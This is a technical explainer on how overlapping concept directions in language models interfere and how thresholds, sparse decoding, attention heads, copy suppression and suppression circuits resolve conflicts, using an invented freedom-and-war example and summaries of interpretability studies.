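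These studies predict very little about an essay on whether war can bring freedom, because such an essay has no single correct answer to score. CI also ignores the sign of the cosine and cannot show which of the two ideas would dominate the text. People often write about freedom and war together, so some of the overlap between the two concepts could be the helpful kind.

The picture experiments suggest a narrower prediction. When a model is asked whether a passage about another topic, such as war, also mentions freedom, it might be wrong more often if that topic's direction is closer to freedom's. Testing this would take several hundred passages in the same format, covering war and many other topics, with freedom left out of half of them. The passages would also need matched vocabulary, since a war passage full of words such as "liberation" could mislead a model whatever the angle between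 the two directions.

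## Filtering out overlap with thresholds and decoders

A later part of the network can correct an inflated reading before it causes an error, and researchers can also correct the readings they take from a model. The methods below try to recover how strongly each concept is present. They do not determine which concept should then shape the answer, which depends on context.

### Thresholds

Suppose *freedom* is the only active concept, at strength 1.0, and its cosine with *war* is 0.3. The reading for *war* is then 0.3. A ReLU with an offset of −0.35 turns this reading into max(0, 0.3 − 0.35) = 0, which removes the false signal. The same offset works less well in other cases.

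| Invented case | True war | War reads | After the offset and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only freedom at 1.0, cosine 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Only freedom at 1.0, cosine 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Only war at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Only war at 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Freedom at 1.0 and war at 0.8, cosine 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.10 | 0.75 |

An offset of −0.6 would remove the false signal in the second row, but it would also cut the true signal of 0.8 to 0.2. With an offset of −0.35, a later layer could divide the remaining signals by 0.65. This would restore a true signal of 1.0 to full strength and bring 0.8 back to 0.69, but it would also raise the false signal from 0.25 to 0.38. A hard cutoff that passes every reading above 0.35 unchanged would preserve both the true 0.8 and the false 0.6.

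Thresholds work best when the overlap is negative. Shi and colleagues work through an extreme case in which two concepts share one dimension and point in opposite directions. Each is either absent or present at strength 1, independently of the other. Two ReLUs, one for each sign, recover both concepts perfectly unless both are present, in which case the concepts cancel and the vector is zero. If each concept appears in 5% of texts, the ReLUs achieve an R² of about 0.95 for each. The best linear reading has an R² of 0.5, however rare the concepts are.

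Even so, in the worst case, thresholds do not greatly increase the number of concepts a layer can store. Garg and colleagues proved that their lower bound on dimensions still holds when each reading has an offset and an activation function and only has to classify a concept as present or absent.

### Solving for both concepts

When freedom and war are both active, a better method uses the two readings together. Write z_F and z_W for the true strengths, r_F and r_W for the readings, and ρ for the cosine. Then

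r_F = z_F + ρz_W

r_W = ρz_F + z_W

These are two equations with two unknowns, and their solution is

z_F = (r_F − ρr_W) / (1 − ρ²)

z_W = (r_W − ρr_F) / (1 − ρ²)

For the earlier readings of 1.24 and 1.10 at a cosine of 0.3, z_F is (1.24 − 0.33) / 0.91 = 1.0 and z_W is (1.10 − 0.372) / 0.91 = 0.8, which are the true values. The correction still helps when the cosine is somewhat off. Using 0.2 instead of 0.3 gives 1.06 and 0.89, which are much closer to the true values than the uncorrected readings are.

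A network can do all this in one linear step, by reading freedom along the vector

b_F = (v_F − ρv_W) / (1 − ρ²)

where v_F and v_W are the unit-length concept directions. This is a separate probe vector of the kind that Garg and colleagues describe. It is perpendicular to v_W, and its dot product with v_F is 1.

### The price in noise

Real activations also contain many other concepts and random variation. Treat all of this as noise with variance σ² in every direction. The noise in a reading has variance σ² times the squared length of the vector used to read it. A concept direction has length 1, but the corrected vector is longer:

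|b_F|² = (1 − 2ρ² + ρ²) / (1 − ρ²)² = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

| Cosine | Noise variance grows by a factor of | Typical noise grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| 0.6 | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 2.29 |

The closer the two directions are, the more the correction depends on the small difference between them, and the more it amplifies any noise in that difference.

The correction therefore does not always reduce the average error. Leaving the freedom reading uncorrected adds an average squared error of ρ² times the average squared strength of war, while correcting it adds σ²ρ² / (1 − ρ²). The correction helps only if war's average squared strength is greater than σ² / (1 − ρ²). Suppose the typical noise σ is 0.2 and war is active at 0.8 in one text out of ten, for an average squared strength of 0.064. At a cosine ρ of 0.3 the limit is 0.044, so the correction helps. At 0.9 the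 limit is 0.21, so the uncorrected reading is more accurate on average.

### Using the fact that few concepts are active

Linear correction cannot be exact when there are more concepts than dimensions. Shi and colleagues give formulas for the total error when the directions are spread as evenly as possible and the concepts vary independently around zero with a variance of 1. For five concepts arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions, simple readings have a total squared error of 7.5, which is worse than the error of 5 from answering zero for every concept. The best linear reading lowers the error to 3.

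Sparse decoding does better by assuming that only a few concepts are active at a time. Suppose two different sets of strengths, each with at most k active concepts, produced the same vector. Subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. If no 2k directions can cancel in this way, only one set of strengths with at most k active concepts can produce that vector. For k = 2, any four directions must be linearly independent, which requires at least four dimensions.

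Checking every combination of thousands of concepts would take far too long. A method called basis pursuit instead finds the strengths that reproduce the vector exactly and have the smallest total, ignoring signs. In an invented two-dimensional example, freedom is (1, 0), war is (0.6, 0.8) and law is (0.6, −0.8). The vector (1, 0) could represent freedom at strength 1.0, or war and law at 0.83 each. The totals are 1.0 and 1.67, so basis pursuit returns freedom. It would return freedom even if the passage were about war and law, because two dimensions are too few to tell pairs of concepts apart.

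### What compressed sensing guarantees

Compressed sensing gives conditions under which this choice is always right. If there is no noise and the concepts' directions are suitable, basis pursuit exactly recovers every combination of up to k concepts. Random directions are usually suitable if the number of dimensions is proportional to k log(n/k), where n is the total number of concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares this with linear reading for a million concepts, of which 100 are active. Leaving out constant factors, it gets about 920 dimensions for sparse decoding and 20,000 for linear reading. In the paper's simulations, sparse decoding began to work at about twice the number of dimensions given by its formula. That would be about 1,840 here, which is still fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of a typical language model.

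With noise, exact recovery is impossible, but the error stays in proportion to the noise if the directions satisfy the restricted isometry property. This property requires that, for any strengths z with at most 2k active concepts,

(1 − δ)|z|² ≤ |Wz|² ≤ (1 + δ)|z|²

where W is the matrix of concept directions and δ is a number below 1. For just two concepts, δ is the absolute value of their cosine. Now suppose two explanations with at most k concepts each lie within a distance ε of the observed vector. Their vectors can differ by at most 2ε, so their strengths can differ by at most 2ε / √(1 − δ). At δ = 0.3, that is 2.4 times ε.

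The usual method for noisy vectors chooses strengths that minimise

½|h − Wz|² + λ|z|₁

where h is the activation vector, |z|₁ is the total strength ignoring signs, and λ sets the penalty on it. When only one concept is available and its strength cannot be negative, the solution is max(0, r − λ), which is an ordinary threshold with the same loss of signal.

With several concepts, the method estimates each one from the part of its reading that the others don't explain. In the case where the threshold failed, only freedom was active, and its cosine with war was 0.6. At λ = 0.1, the method estimates freedom at 0.9, which accounts for 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 of war's reading of 0.6. The remaining 0.06 is below λ, so the estimate for war is exactly zero.

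An algorithm called ISTA finds this solution in repeated passes. On each pass, it reads every concept from the part of the vector not yet explained, adds a fraction of each reading (the step size) to that concept's estimate, subtracts a small threshold and sets negative results to zero. With a step size of 0.6, the first pass gives 0.54 for freedom and 0.30 for war. The war estimate then shrinks with every pass and reaches zero on the eighth. FISTA is a faster version of ISTA.

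### Where probes and sparse autoencoders fail

These guarantees assume that the decoder has the right directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested what happens when it has to learn them. They mixed artificial concepts into fewer dimensions than there were concepts, and left some combinations out of the training data. For example, training passages might combine freedom with war, and war with law, while test passages combine freedom with law. A linear probe for freedom can do well in training by relying partly on war, but then fail when war is missing.

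With the true directions, FISTA classified new combinations with about 97% accuracy at every size from 50 to 10,000 concepts. The information was therefore present in the vectors. (The paper also scores how well the recovered strengths match the true ones, where 1 is perfect, but gives the lowest score for this method as 0.95 in one place and 0.83 in another.)

Classical dictionary learning was the best method when the directions had to be learned. It alternates between estimating the strengths with FISTA and adjusting the directions. With up to 500 concepts, it reached 92% on new combinations, against 83% for a linear probe. With 10,000 concepts, its recovery score fell to about 0.3, and the probe did better. SAEs offered no consistent advantage over a probe on the raw vectors at any size.

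An SAE could fail because its encoder detects the concepts poorly or because its directions are wrong. To find out which, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the SAE's directions and replaced its encoder with FISTA. This brought no meaningful improvement, which suggests that the directions were the problem. In a test with 100 concepts, ten of them active, in 47 dimensions, the SAEs did worse than the linear probe however much training data they had, while dictionary learning improved from about 0.5 to 0.98 with 1,000 examples.

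The results on real language models are much closer:

| Average accuracy on text classification | Dictionary learning | SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

Dictionary learning beat the SAE on all eight Gemma datasets and the linear probe on six, but its average lead over the probe was under 0.2 percentage points on both models. These tests did not hold out any combinations of concepts, so they provide little evidence about the failure that motivated the study. The advice in the title is sound when the directions are known or can be learned. If a researcher has only the directions for freedom and war, sparse decoding adds little to the two-by-two correction, because it cannot attribute any part of the vector to the thousands of other concepts that may be active.

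### Computing with overlapping concepts

A model has to combine concepts as well as read them back. To recognise a war of independence, for example, a layer may need a new feature that is active only when freedom and war are both present. With a million concepts, giving every possible pair its own neuron would take about 500 billion neurons. Computation in superposition means computing more of these new features than there are neurons.

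Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed a layer that does this for every pair at once, with concepts that are either present (1) or absent (0):

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the concepts, with a weight of 1.
2. Give each neuron an offset of −1 and a ReLU. It then outputs 0 if at most one of its concepts is present, 1 if two are, and 2 if three are.
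3. To read "freedom and war", average the outputs of all neurons connected to both.

Suppose 40 neurons are connected to both freedom and war, and four of these are also connected to law. If freedom and war are present without law, all 40 neurons output 1 and the average is 1. If freedom and law are present without war, only the four shared neurons respond and the average is 0.1. If all three concepts are present, the average is 1.1. In all three cases, a threshold of 0.5 correctly shows whether freedom and war are both present. Each neuron is used for many pairs of concepts (one connected to ten concepts is used for 45 pairs), but the errors stay small because few concepts are present at once.

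For a fixed error and a fixed number of active concepts, the required number of neurons grows only like a power of log n when each concept has its own input. If the inputs overlap, it grows roughly like √n. Both growth rates are for very large n. Shi and colleagues calculate that the logarithmic term alone, log₂⁸ n, is about 25 billion for a million concepts, so the theorem does not show that a layer of realistic size could work this way.

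### Storing is cheaper than computing

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), Adler and Shavit found that computing features takes far more neurons than storing them. As few as O(log m) neurons can store m features when few are active at once. Computing m features takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons for the problems they studied, and they designed a network that comes close to this limit.

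The lower bound comes from counting. Suppose an architecture must be able to produce m outputs in any order, with its weights determining which order. There are m! orders, so the weights must hold about m log m bits to specify one. A layer with d neurons has about d² weights, and if each holds a fixed number of bits, d must be at least about √(m log m). If we use natural logarithms and ignore constant factors, a million features would need about 14 neurons to store and 3,700 to compute.

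Shi and colleagues point out that this bound applies to an architecture that must handle every task in a family. A single fixed task can need fewer neurons, which is why Hänni and colleagues' layer can compute all pairs with fewer than the bound suggests.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes every pair of concepts readable. So detecting "freedom and war" in a model's activations with a probe does not show that the model learned to compute the combination, let alone that it uses it.

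### Do trained networks compute this way?

In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs. It had a lower error than a network that handles 50 of the inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, so the result looked like computation in superposition.

In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to an unintended change in the task. The network's residual connection and random embedding changed the task from ReLU(x) to ReLU(x) + Mx, where M mixes each input into the targets for the others. When they set M to zero, the advantage disappeared. A network trained with M also lost its advantage after further training without M. They could not fully explain how the original network worked, but the evidence against the first interpretation is strong.

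In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and changed how training measured error. When they minimised squared error, as training ordinarily does, their network again learned half of the inputs and ignored the others. When they minimised the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. Suppose a network can have errors of either 0 and 1 on two inputs, or 0.75 on both. The squared errors add up to 1 for the first option and 1.13 for the second, which favours ignoring one input. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.63, so minimising them favours learning both inputs partially.

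The trained network combines several of the methods already described. Each input strongly activates a group of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 groups. Small negative weights keep the other neurons switched off. The output weights are almost a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, which is the many-concept version of the two-by-two correction. Overlap still reduces accuracy, because the network limits leakage between inputs by making its outputs too small. Shi and colleagues report an average slope of about 0.81, where 1 would be exact.

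When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's pattern of activity onto another input's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second input in every pair they tested. A network that ignores half of the inputs had 28 times the trained network's error. These results are convincing evidence, but only for one small network and one task. Heimersheim co-authored all three papers, so the dispute is partly researchers correcting their own work. In separate experiments on small networks trained on pairs of concepts, Adler and colleagues found one of the routing methods from Adler and Shavit's design.

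### Signs of filtering in language models

Evidence from language models is less direct. Researchers apply sparse decoding to a model's activations, and its modest success on Gemma does not show that Gemma itself decodes them this way. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives examples of compound words in superposition in Pythia-1B. A compound word is a natural case of combining two features. Probes on the actual neurons in early layers generally detected compounds better than probes on random mixtures of those neurons. This suggests that the neurons have a particular role in representing compounds, but not that they work like Hänni and colleagues' layer.

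In theory, a deep network that computes in superposition has to remove interference repeatedly, or errors build up from layer to layer. It should therefore respond less to small changes in arbitrary directions than to those along real features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They turned an early-layer activation towards a chosen direction and measured the change near the end of the model. Small turns had little effect. They then recorded how far they had to turn the activation to get a large effect, both towards single concept directions, such as wealth or gender, and towards mixtures of two.

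An exponent, p, summarises the results. At p = 2, a mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs the same disturbance as either direction alone. At higher p, the mixture needs more. Random directions gave a p of about 2, and concept directions about 2.3. At 2.3, an equal mixture needs a disturbance just about 5% larger, compared with 41% if only the larger component counted. The effect appeared in all six models, but it is small. It shows that the models are more sensitive to certain directions, but it does not identify the neurons or thresholds responsible.

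## Choosing between active concepts with attention and suppression

The exact strengths of two active concepts do not determine which word a model should write next. In the invented passage "The colony had no freedom. They went to war for their", freedom and war are both present, so neither is a false signal to remove. Freedom favours "independence" as the next word, while war might favour "neighbours", as in "They went to war with their neighbours". The model can choose between the concepts by bringing in more information about one than the other, or by weakening one concept's effect on the output.

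### How attention selects context

Each attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel and have separate weights. At the last token, "their", a head takes three steps:

1. It computes a query from the residual stream at "their" and a key from the stream at every position up to that point.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides it by the square root of the key's dimension. Softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1.
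3. It computes a value from the stream at each position, averages the values using the weights, and adds a linear transformation of the result to the stream at "their".

Queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, and values determine what it writes. The query at "their" can depend on the word before it because earlier layers have brought information about that word to "their". In this invented example, changing "for" to "with" changes the query, and only three positions matter.

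| Position | Score after "for" | Weight | Score after "with" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "freedom" | 2.0 | 67% | 0.5 | 16% |
| "war" | 1.0 | 24% | 2.0 | 74% |
| "They" | 0 | 9% | 0 | 10% |

Suppose that, at full attention weight, the value from "freedom" would add 3 to the logit of "independence", and the value from "war" would add 3 to the logit of "neighbours". If nothing else affected these two candidates, "independence" would have a probability of 78% after "for" and 15% after "with". The probability changes only because the attention weights differ, since freedom and war are equally strong in both versions.

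Overlap can affect the attention weights too, since the scores are dot products, but a strong query can remove most of the effect. If the key at "war" matches a query for freedom 30% as well as the key at "freedom" does, the scores might be 1.2 and 4, and softmax then gives "war" only 6% of the weight. With a weaker query and scores of 0.3 and 1, "war" gets 33%.

Attention weights can choose between two concepts only if the concepts are at different positions. In "war of independence", the vector at "independence" may already contain both, and an attention weight scales them equally. The head's value matrix would have to pass on one concept and drop the other, or a later MLP would have to separate them.

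### Settling on one meaning

Attention also helps work out the intended meaning of an ambiguous word, a task called word-sense disambiguation. In "price war", as in the earlier "bank" example, only one meaning is right, whereas the passage about the colony involves both freedom and war.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied a similar problem. In 40 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the country name's input vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors. They used 16 pairs of countries and varied the mixture gradually from one country to the other. At each layer, they measured where the activation lay on the line between the activations for the two unmixed names.

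In the early layers, the activation changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed near one country until the mixture reached a threshold, then jumped to the other. Even with the most ambiguous mixtures, activations in the middle and late layers tended to lie near one country or the other, depending on the sentence.

The middle layers can therefore turn a gradual mixture into a nearly all-or-nothing choice. The experiment differs from ordinary disambiguation because the ambiguity was artificial and the sentences gave no clear reason to prefer either country. It also is not evidence that a model would drop freedom or war when a passage is about both.

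### Holding several concepts at once

The same paper tests whether concepts compete for space. It uses the Jacobian lens, which finds a direction at each layer for every token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, now or later, on average over 1,000 prompts. Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space. They compare it to the "global workspace" in a theory of the brain, where a small selection of information becomes available to many processes at once.

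In the middle layers, the J-space typically held about 25 active directions and accounted for less than 10% of the variance in activations. To see how many ideas these directions represent, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and recorded which of the words were in the lens's top 25 at each comma.

When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present across the middle layers combined, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 appeared after the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet reached. The limit therefore seems to apply more to separate topics than to individual words.

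A new topic quickly displaced the old one. After eight animal words, a single colour word was enough for colours to dominate the readout, and most of the animals disappeared. The passage of tokens alone doesn't explain this, because when the category didn't change, words stayed in the readout long after the model had read them.

This is good evidence that contents displace one another, but it doesn't show how. The colour features could suppress the animal features, or the model could stop renewing the animal features once they no longer help it predict the list. Removing the colour features from the activations and checking whether the animal features return would help distinguish these explanations.

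Freedom and war might coexist more easily than animals and colours, since a passage about independence connects them. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model to think about two concepts at once, it could represent both, even at the same token. It had difficulty when it had to represent a concept while solving a multi-step arithmetic problem.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) question how closely this resembles competition in the brain. The two neuroscientists helped develop the workspace theory, which predicts that content enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all. They wrote that this all-or-nothing entry "remains to be fully demonstrated" and suggested showing a model images at gradually increasing contrast, to see whether the J-space responds at a threshold while earlier layers respond smoothly. After their first draft,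 the Anthropic team added analyses, including the ambiguous inputs and the arithmetic task. Dehaene and Naccache accept that these point to a system with limited capacity, but consider it unclear whether its limits resemble those of the human brain.

### Active concepts that do not steer the next word

A concept can be active in the J-space and still have little influence on the next word. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the representation of Spanish with that of French while the model read a Spanish passage. The model answered French when asked which language the passage was in, and gave the franc instead of the peseta when asked for the currency used before the euro. But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. A strong freedom signal might similarly affect an answer about the colony's motives without affecting the next word of the story.

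Attention heads help carry these concepts from one position to another. The researchers switched off the 1% of middle-layer heads that relayed J-space directions most strongly and accurately. In the most affected layers, 67% of the lens's top 25 words remained, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads in the same layers. The model's most likely next word changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. These heads therefore affect which concepts are available at a position much more than they affect routine predictions.

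### Suppressing a repeated word

A model can also favour one word by lowering the score of another. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found an attention head in GPT-2 Small that mostly does this. One of their examples is the saying "All's fair in love and war":

1. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again, copying it from the context.
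2. The head, called L10H7 because it is head 7 in layer 10, attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

The model's weights fit this description. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token made it one of the ten tokens whose scores the head lowered most. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything except copy suppression from the head's output, what remained accounted for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions across ordinary web text. They could not say exactly what determines when the head acts, or how strongly.

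In the invented passage about the colony, suppose "independence" has a logit of 2.0 and earlier components have raised the logit of the repeated word "war" to 1.0. If these are the only candidates, "independence" has a probability of 73%. If the head then lowers the logit of "war" by 2.0, the probability of "independence" rises to 95%. The head would be responding to the repetition, not to a conflict in meaning, and the concept of war could remain active at other positions.

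This also shows why attention weights can mislead. Here the head attends strongly to "war" in order to make it less likely.

### Known facts against false statements

In *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), Ortu, Jin and colleagues studied prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model could recall "Apple" or copy "Google". For 10,000 such prompts, they multiplied each component's output by the unembedding matrix to see which answer it favoured.

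GPT-2 Small favored the copied answer over the competing one 96% of the time, and the larger Pythia-6.9B did so about 70% of the time. In GPT-2 Small, the answers competed mainly after the fifth of 12 layers, and attention contributed more to this competition than the MLPs did.

The heads that helped the fact most were L10H7, the head from the copy-suppression study, and L11H10. Together they accounted for about 70% of the attention output that favoured the fact ("Apple") over the copied answer ("Google"). They attended to "Google" and lowered its score rather than raising the score of "Apple". Switching both heads off reduced the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

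The researchers then multiplied these two heads' attention to the false answer by five, which raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%. Doing the same to three heads in Pythia raised that model's share from 30% to 50%. However, the multiplication came after the softmax, so a weight of 0.4 would become 2.0, and attention weights normally can't exceed 1. The result shows that changing a few heads can have a large effect on the answer, but not that these heads normally have this much influence.

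### How far the result extends

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues reproduced the main pattern in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-6.9B in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025). They first had to correct the data. The original study was supposed to include only facts the models knew, but GPT-2 Small's top prediction was correct for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts.

The specialised heads were much harder to find in Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off the head that most favoured the false answer, or multiplying by five the attention of the two heads that most favoured the fact, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. This model may spread the work over more heads, or the method may not detect the right ones.

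The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the attention heads did. When the second sentence was changed to a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 Small gave the fact in 49.8% of cases, compared with 5.0% before. The two sets of prompts were not identical, but the difference is large enough to matter. Much of the apparent conflict in the original prompts seems to have come from the model's tendency to complete a repeated sentence in the same way.

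Subject matter also had a large effect. More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers, and many of their product names, such as "Honda Aviator", included the correct company's name. Boosting the two heads made the fact win more often than the copied answer in these categories and in a related one, internet and telecoms, but in no others.

This complicates another finding by Ortu and colleagues, who sorted their prompts by how similar the two answers were in a separate word-embedding model. The more similar the answers were, the more often the language model favored the factual one. In Pythia-6.9B, it did so almost 45% of the time for highly similar pairs. The subject of the prompts, rather than overlap between concepts, could explain some of this pattern, because two car makers or two software companies are similar words and their products often reveal the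 answer.

These experiments are only an analogy for the case of freedom and war. Apple and Google are competing answers to one question, and at most one is correct, but freedom and war can both apply to the same passage, and the model may need both concepts to continue it well.

### One feature switching off another

Features inside the model can also suppress other features, before the effect reaches any particular word. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced an example in Gemma3-27B. They added the direction for a concept, such as bread, to the residual stream at layer 37 of 62, then asked the model whether it detected an "injected thought". The model said yes in about 39% of trials with an injection and always said no without one.

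They looked for the cause with transcoders, which approximate an MLP with a large set of sparse features. One group, the gate features, pushes the answer towards "No" and is most active when no concept has been injected. Another group, the evidence carriers, becomes more active as the injection gets stronger and suppresses the gate features, which makes "Yes" more likely.

The model uses interference to suppress a gate. An evidence carrier writes along a direction that has a negative dot product with the gate's read direction, which lowers the gate's input. In a hypothetical example, a carrier at strength 2 with a dot product of −0.4 would lower the input by 0.8, from 1.0 to 0.2.

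Macar and colleagues tested each link in the circuit:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Return the gates to their no-injection values during an injection | Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1% |
| Copy the gates' values from an injection into a run without one | Detection rose to as much as 25.1% |
| Return the evidence carriers to their no-injection values | The main gate's activity roughly doubled |
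| Return features that favour "Yes" to their no-injection values | Detection hardly changed |

The circuit is unevenly distributed. About 200 gate features were enough to produce the large effects in the table, but there were hundreds of thousands of candidate evidence carriers, and removing the highest-ranked ones reduced detection only modestly. Individual attention heads made no measurable difference.

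Suppressing a report did not erase the concept. When the researchers began the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", the model named the right concept in 57.7% of cases. It still did so in 46.2% of cases with the gates reset to their no-injection values. Likewise, a probe might find a strong war signal in a passage even if other features had kept war from affecting the next word.

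This is also an analogy, because the injected vector is an artificial disturbance and competes with a tendency to answer "No" rather than with a second concept. A comparable circuit for freedom and war would need features for one concept that suppress the other's effects on the output in ordinary text.

### A general push towards "Yes"

An injection could also make the model answer "Yes" without detecting anything, by making it more likely to say "Yes" to any question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Injections at the first layer appeared to give 97.3% detection accuracy. The researchers then made the same injections while asking questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?". At the highest strength, the logit for "Yes" rose relative to "No" by 3.22 for these questions and by 3.19 for the detection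 question.

Gemma may work differently. In 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts, Macar and colleagues found that Gemma detected the injection both when they added the first concept and subtracted the second, and when they did the reverse. A single direction that favours "Yes" could not explain this, because reversing the injection would push Gemma away from "Yes". But many of the gates were also active on ordinary negative answers, so a useful test would be to switch them off and see whether Gemma then agrees that humans can breathe underwater.

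Hahami and colleagues avoided the problem by asking Llama which of ten sentences contained the injection, because a general push towards "Yes" doesn't help answer that question. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, but only when the injection came in the first few layers.

To trace how information about an injected concept reached the model's answer, researchers injected a concept into one of five sentences at layer 2. In the next layer, all 32 attention heads increased their attention to that sentence more than to any other. The correct answer then emerged gradually. Reading the residual stream through the unembedding matrix gave 28% accuracy at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. An injection at a late layer leaves too few layers to complete this process.

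### Does the disturbance fade?

Hahami and colleagues also compared the residual stream with and without an injection. The cosine similarity between the two versions returned towards 1 over later layers, and their difference along the injected direction shrank exponentially. They conclude that the network actively weakens the disturbance. If so, the same process might also weaken one of two competing concepts.

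But both measurements can change in this way without any suppression. The residual stream usually grows as layers add to it, so a fixed disturbance becomes relatively smaller. For example, adding a perpendicular vector of length 6 to a stream of length 10 gives a cosine of 0.86 with the original. If the stream grows to length 60 and the disturbance doesn't change, the cosine rises to 0.995.

Rotation could explain the exponential decline. If each layer rotates a disturbance by the amount that Oskin measured, and the rotations are unrelated to each other, the part of the disturbance along its original direction shrinks by the same proportion at each layer. After nine layers, about 30% of that part remains, even if the disturbance keeps its full size.

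The localisation results also show that some effects of the injection survive, since the correct answer becomes clearer while the original signal seems to fade. To show that the model actively recovers, researchers would have to measure the whole disturbance, including in the new directions it has taken, and find components whose removal makes it last longer. Hahami and colleagues did not trace the recovery to any component.

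### Showing that a component resolves the conflict

To test whether a particular head chooses between freedom and war in the passage about the colony, a researcher first needs to show that both concepts are active and that strengthening each one separately favours a different next word. They can then use the versions with "for" and "with" to ablate or patch the head. Ablation often replaces the head's output with an average, while patching copies its output from one run of the model into another.

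| Test | Result if the head resolves the conflict |
|---|---|
| Ablate the head after "for" | "Independence" loses much of its lead over "neighbours" |
| Patch its output from the "for" version into the "with" version | "Independence" gains on "neighbours" |
| Ablate other heads of similar size in the same layer | Much smaller changes |
| Ablate the head in passages with only one of the concepts | Little change in the next word |
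| Repeat everything with new wording and other wars | Similar results |

The first two tests check whether the head is necessary and whether it is sufficient. Macar and colleagues' gates did fairly well on both, though neither effect was complete. The third test guards against effects that any large change would have, and the fourth against effects unrelated to the conflict. For example, a head that raises "independence" in every political passage would pass the first two tests but fail the fourth.

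It also matters which logit changes. If ablating the head lowers the logit for "independence" and doesn't change the one for "neighbours", the head promotes "independence". If ablation raises the logit for "neighbours", the head was suppressing "neighbours". An increase in the probability of "independence" can't distinguish these cases, because probabilities add up to one, so suppressing "neighbours" also makes "independence" more probable.

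Ablating a component can understate its importance when other components compensate. McDougall and colleagues studied this in sentences where John and Mary visit a shop and Mary then hands something to someone, and the model must predict the name "John". Three heads copy "John" to the output, and two later heads, including L10H7, partly suppress it. If the copying heads add 3 to the logit of "John" and the suppressing heads subtract 1 in response, removing the copying heads also removes the suppression, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 3. In the real model, the two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of this kind of compensation.

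A researcher can partly avoid this by holding later components at their original values during the ablation, which isolates the head's direct effect. Patching also helps because it leaves the head in place and changes only the information it provides.

The test in the final row of the table may be the hardest to pass. The heads found by Ortu and colleagues passed versions of the first two tests in GPT-2 Small, but lost much of their effect on other subjects. For freedom and war, the test set should therefore include indirect wording, such as "What did they hope to win by fighting?", and passages that contain neither "freedom" nor "war". Otherwise, a head that only suppresses repeated words could be mistaken for one that chooses between concepts.

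## Testing and reducing interference by intervention

Lu and colleagues found errors alongside overlap between concepts. To test whether the overlap causes the errors, a researcher can strengthen one concept inside the model and measure the effect on the other. The usual method is steering, which adds a concept's direction to the model's activations to change its output.

### A causal test for freedom and war

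The test needs passages with a known amount of war in them and a question with a definite answer, such as "Is this passage about a war?"

1. At one layer, add α times the freedom direction v_F to the residual stream. Use several values of α, including negative ones.
2. Measure the war reading at this layer and at later ones, estimating the war direction v_W afresh at each layer. At the output, measure the logit of "Yes" relative to "No", for the question about war and for unrelated questions.
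3. Repeat with a version of v_F that has no overlap with v_W.
4. Repeat with random directions.

Projection gives the vector for step 3. If both directions have length 1,

v_F′ = v_F − (v_F · v_W) v_W

At a cosine of 0.3, adding 2v_F raises the war reading at the steered layer by 0.6 in any model, so that rise is arithmetic and not a finding. The test is about what later layers do with it. (A signal that fades along its original direction may only have rotated, as in the injection experiments on Llama.)

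| Vector added (invented test) | War reading at that layer | What a changed answer about war would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 2v_F | +0.6 | Freedom affects war in some way |
| 0.6v_W, the shared part alone | +0.6 | The overlap is enough to have an effect |
| 2v_F′, freedom without the shared part | 0 | Later layers connect the two concepts |
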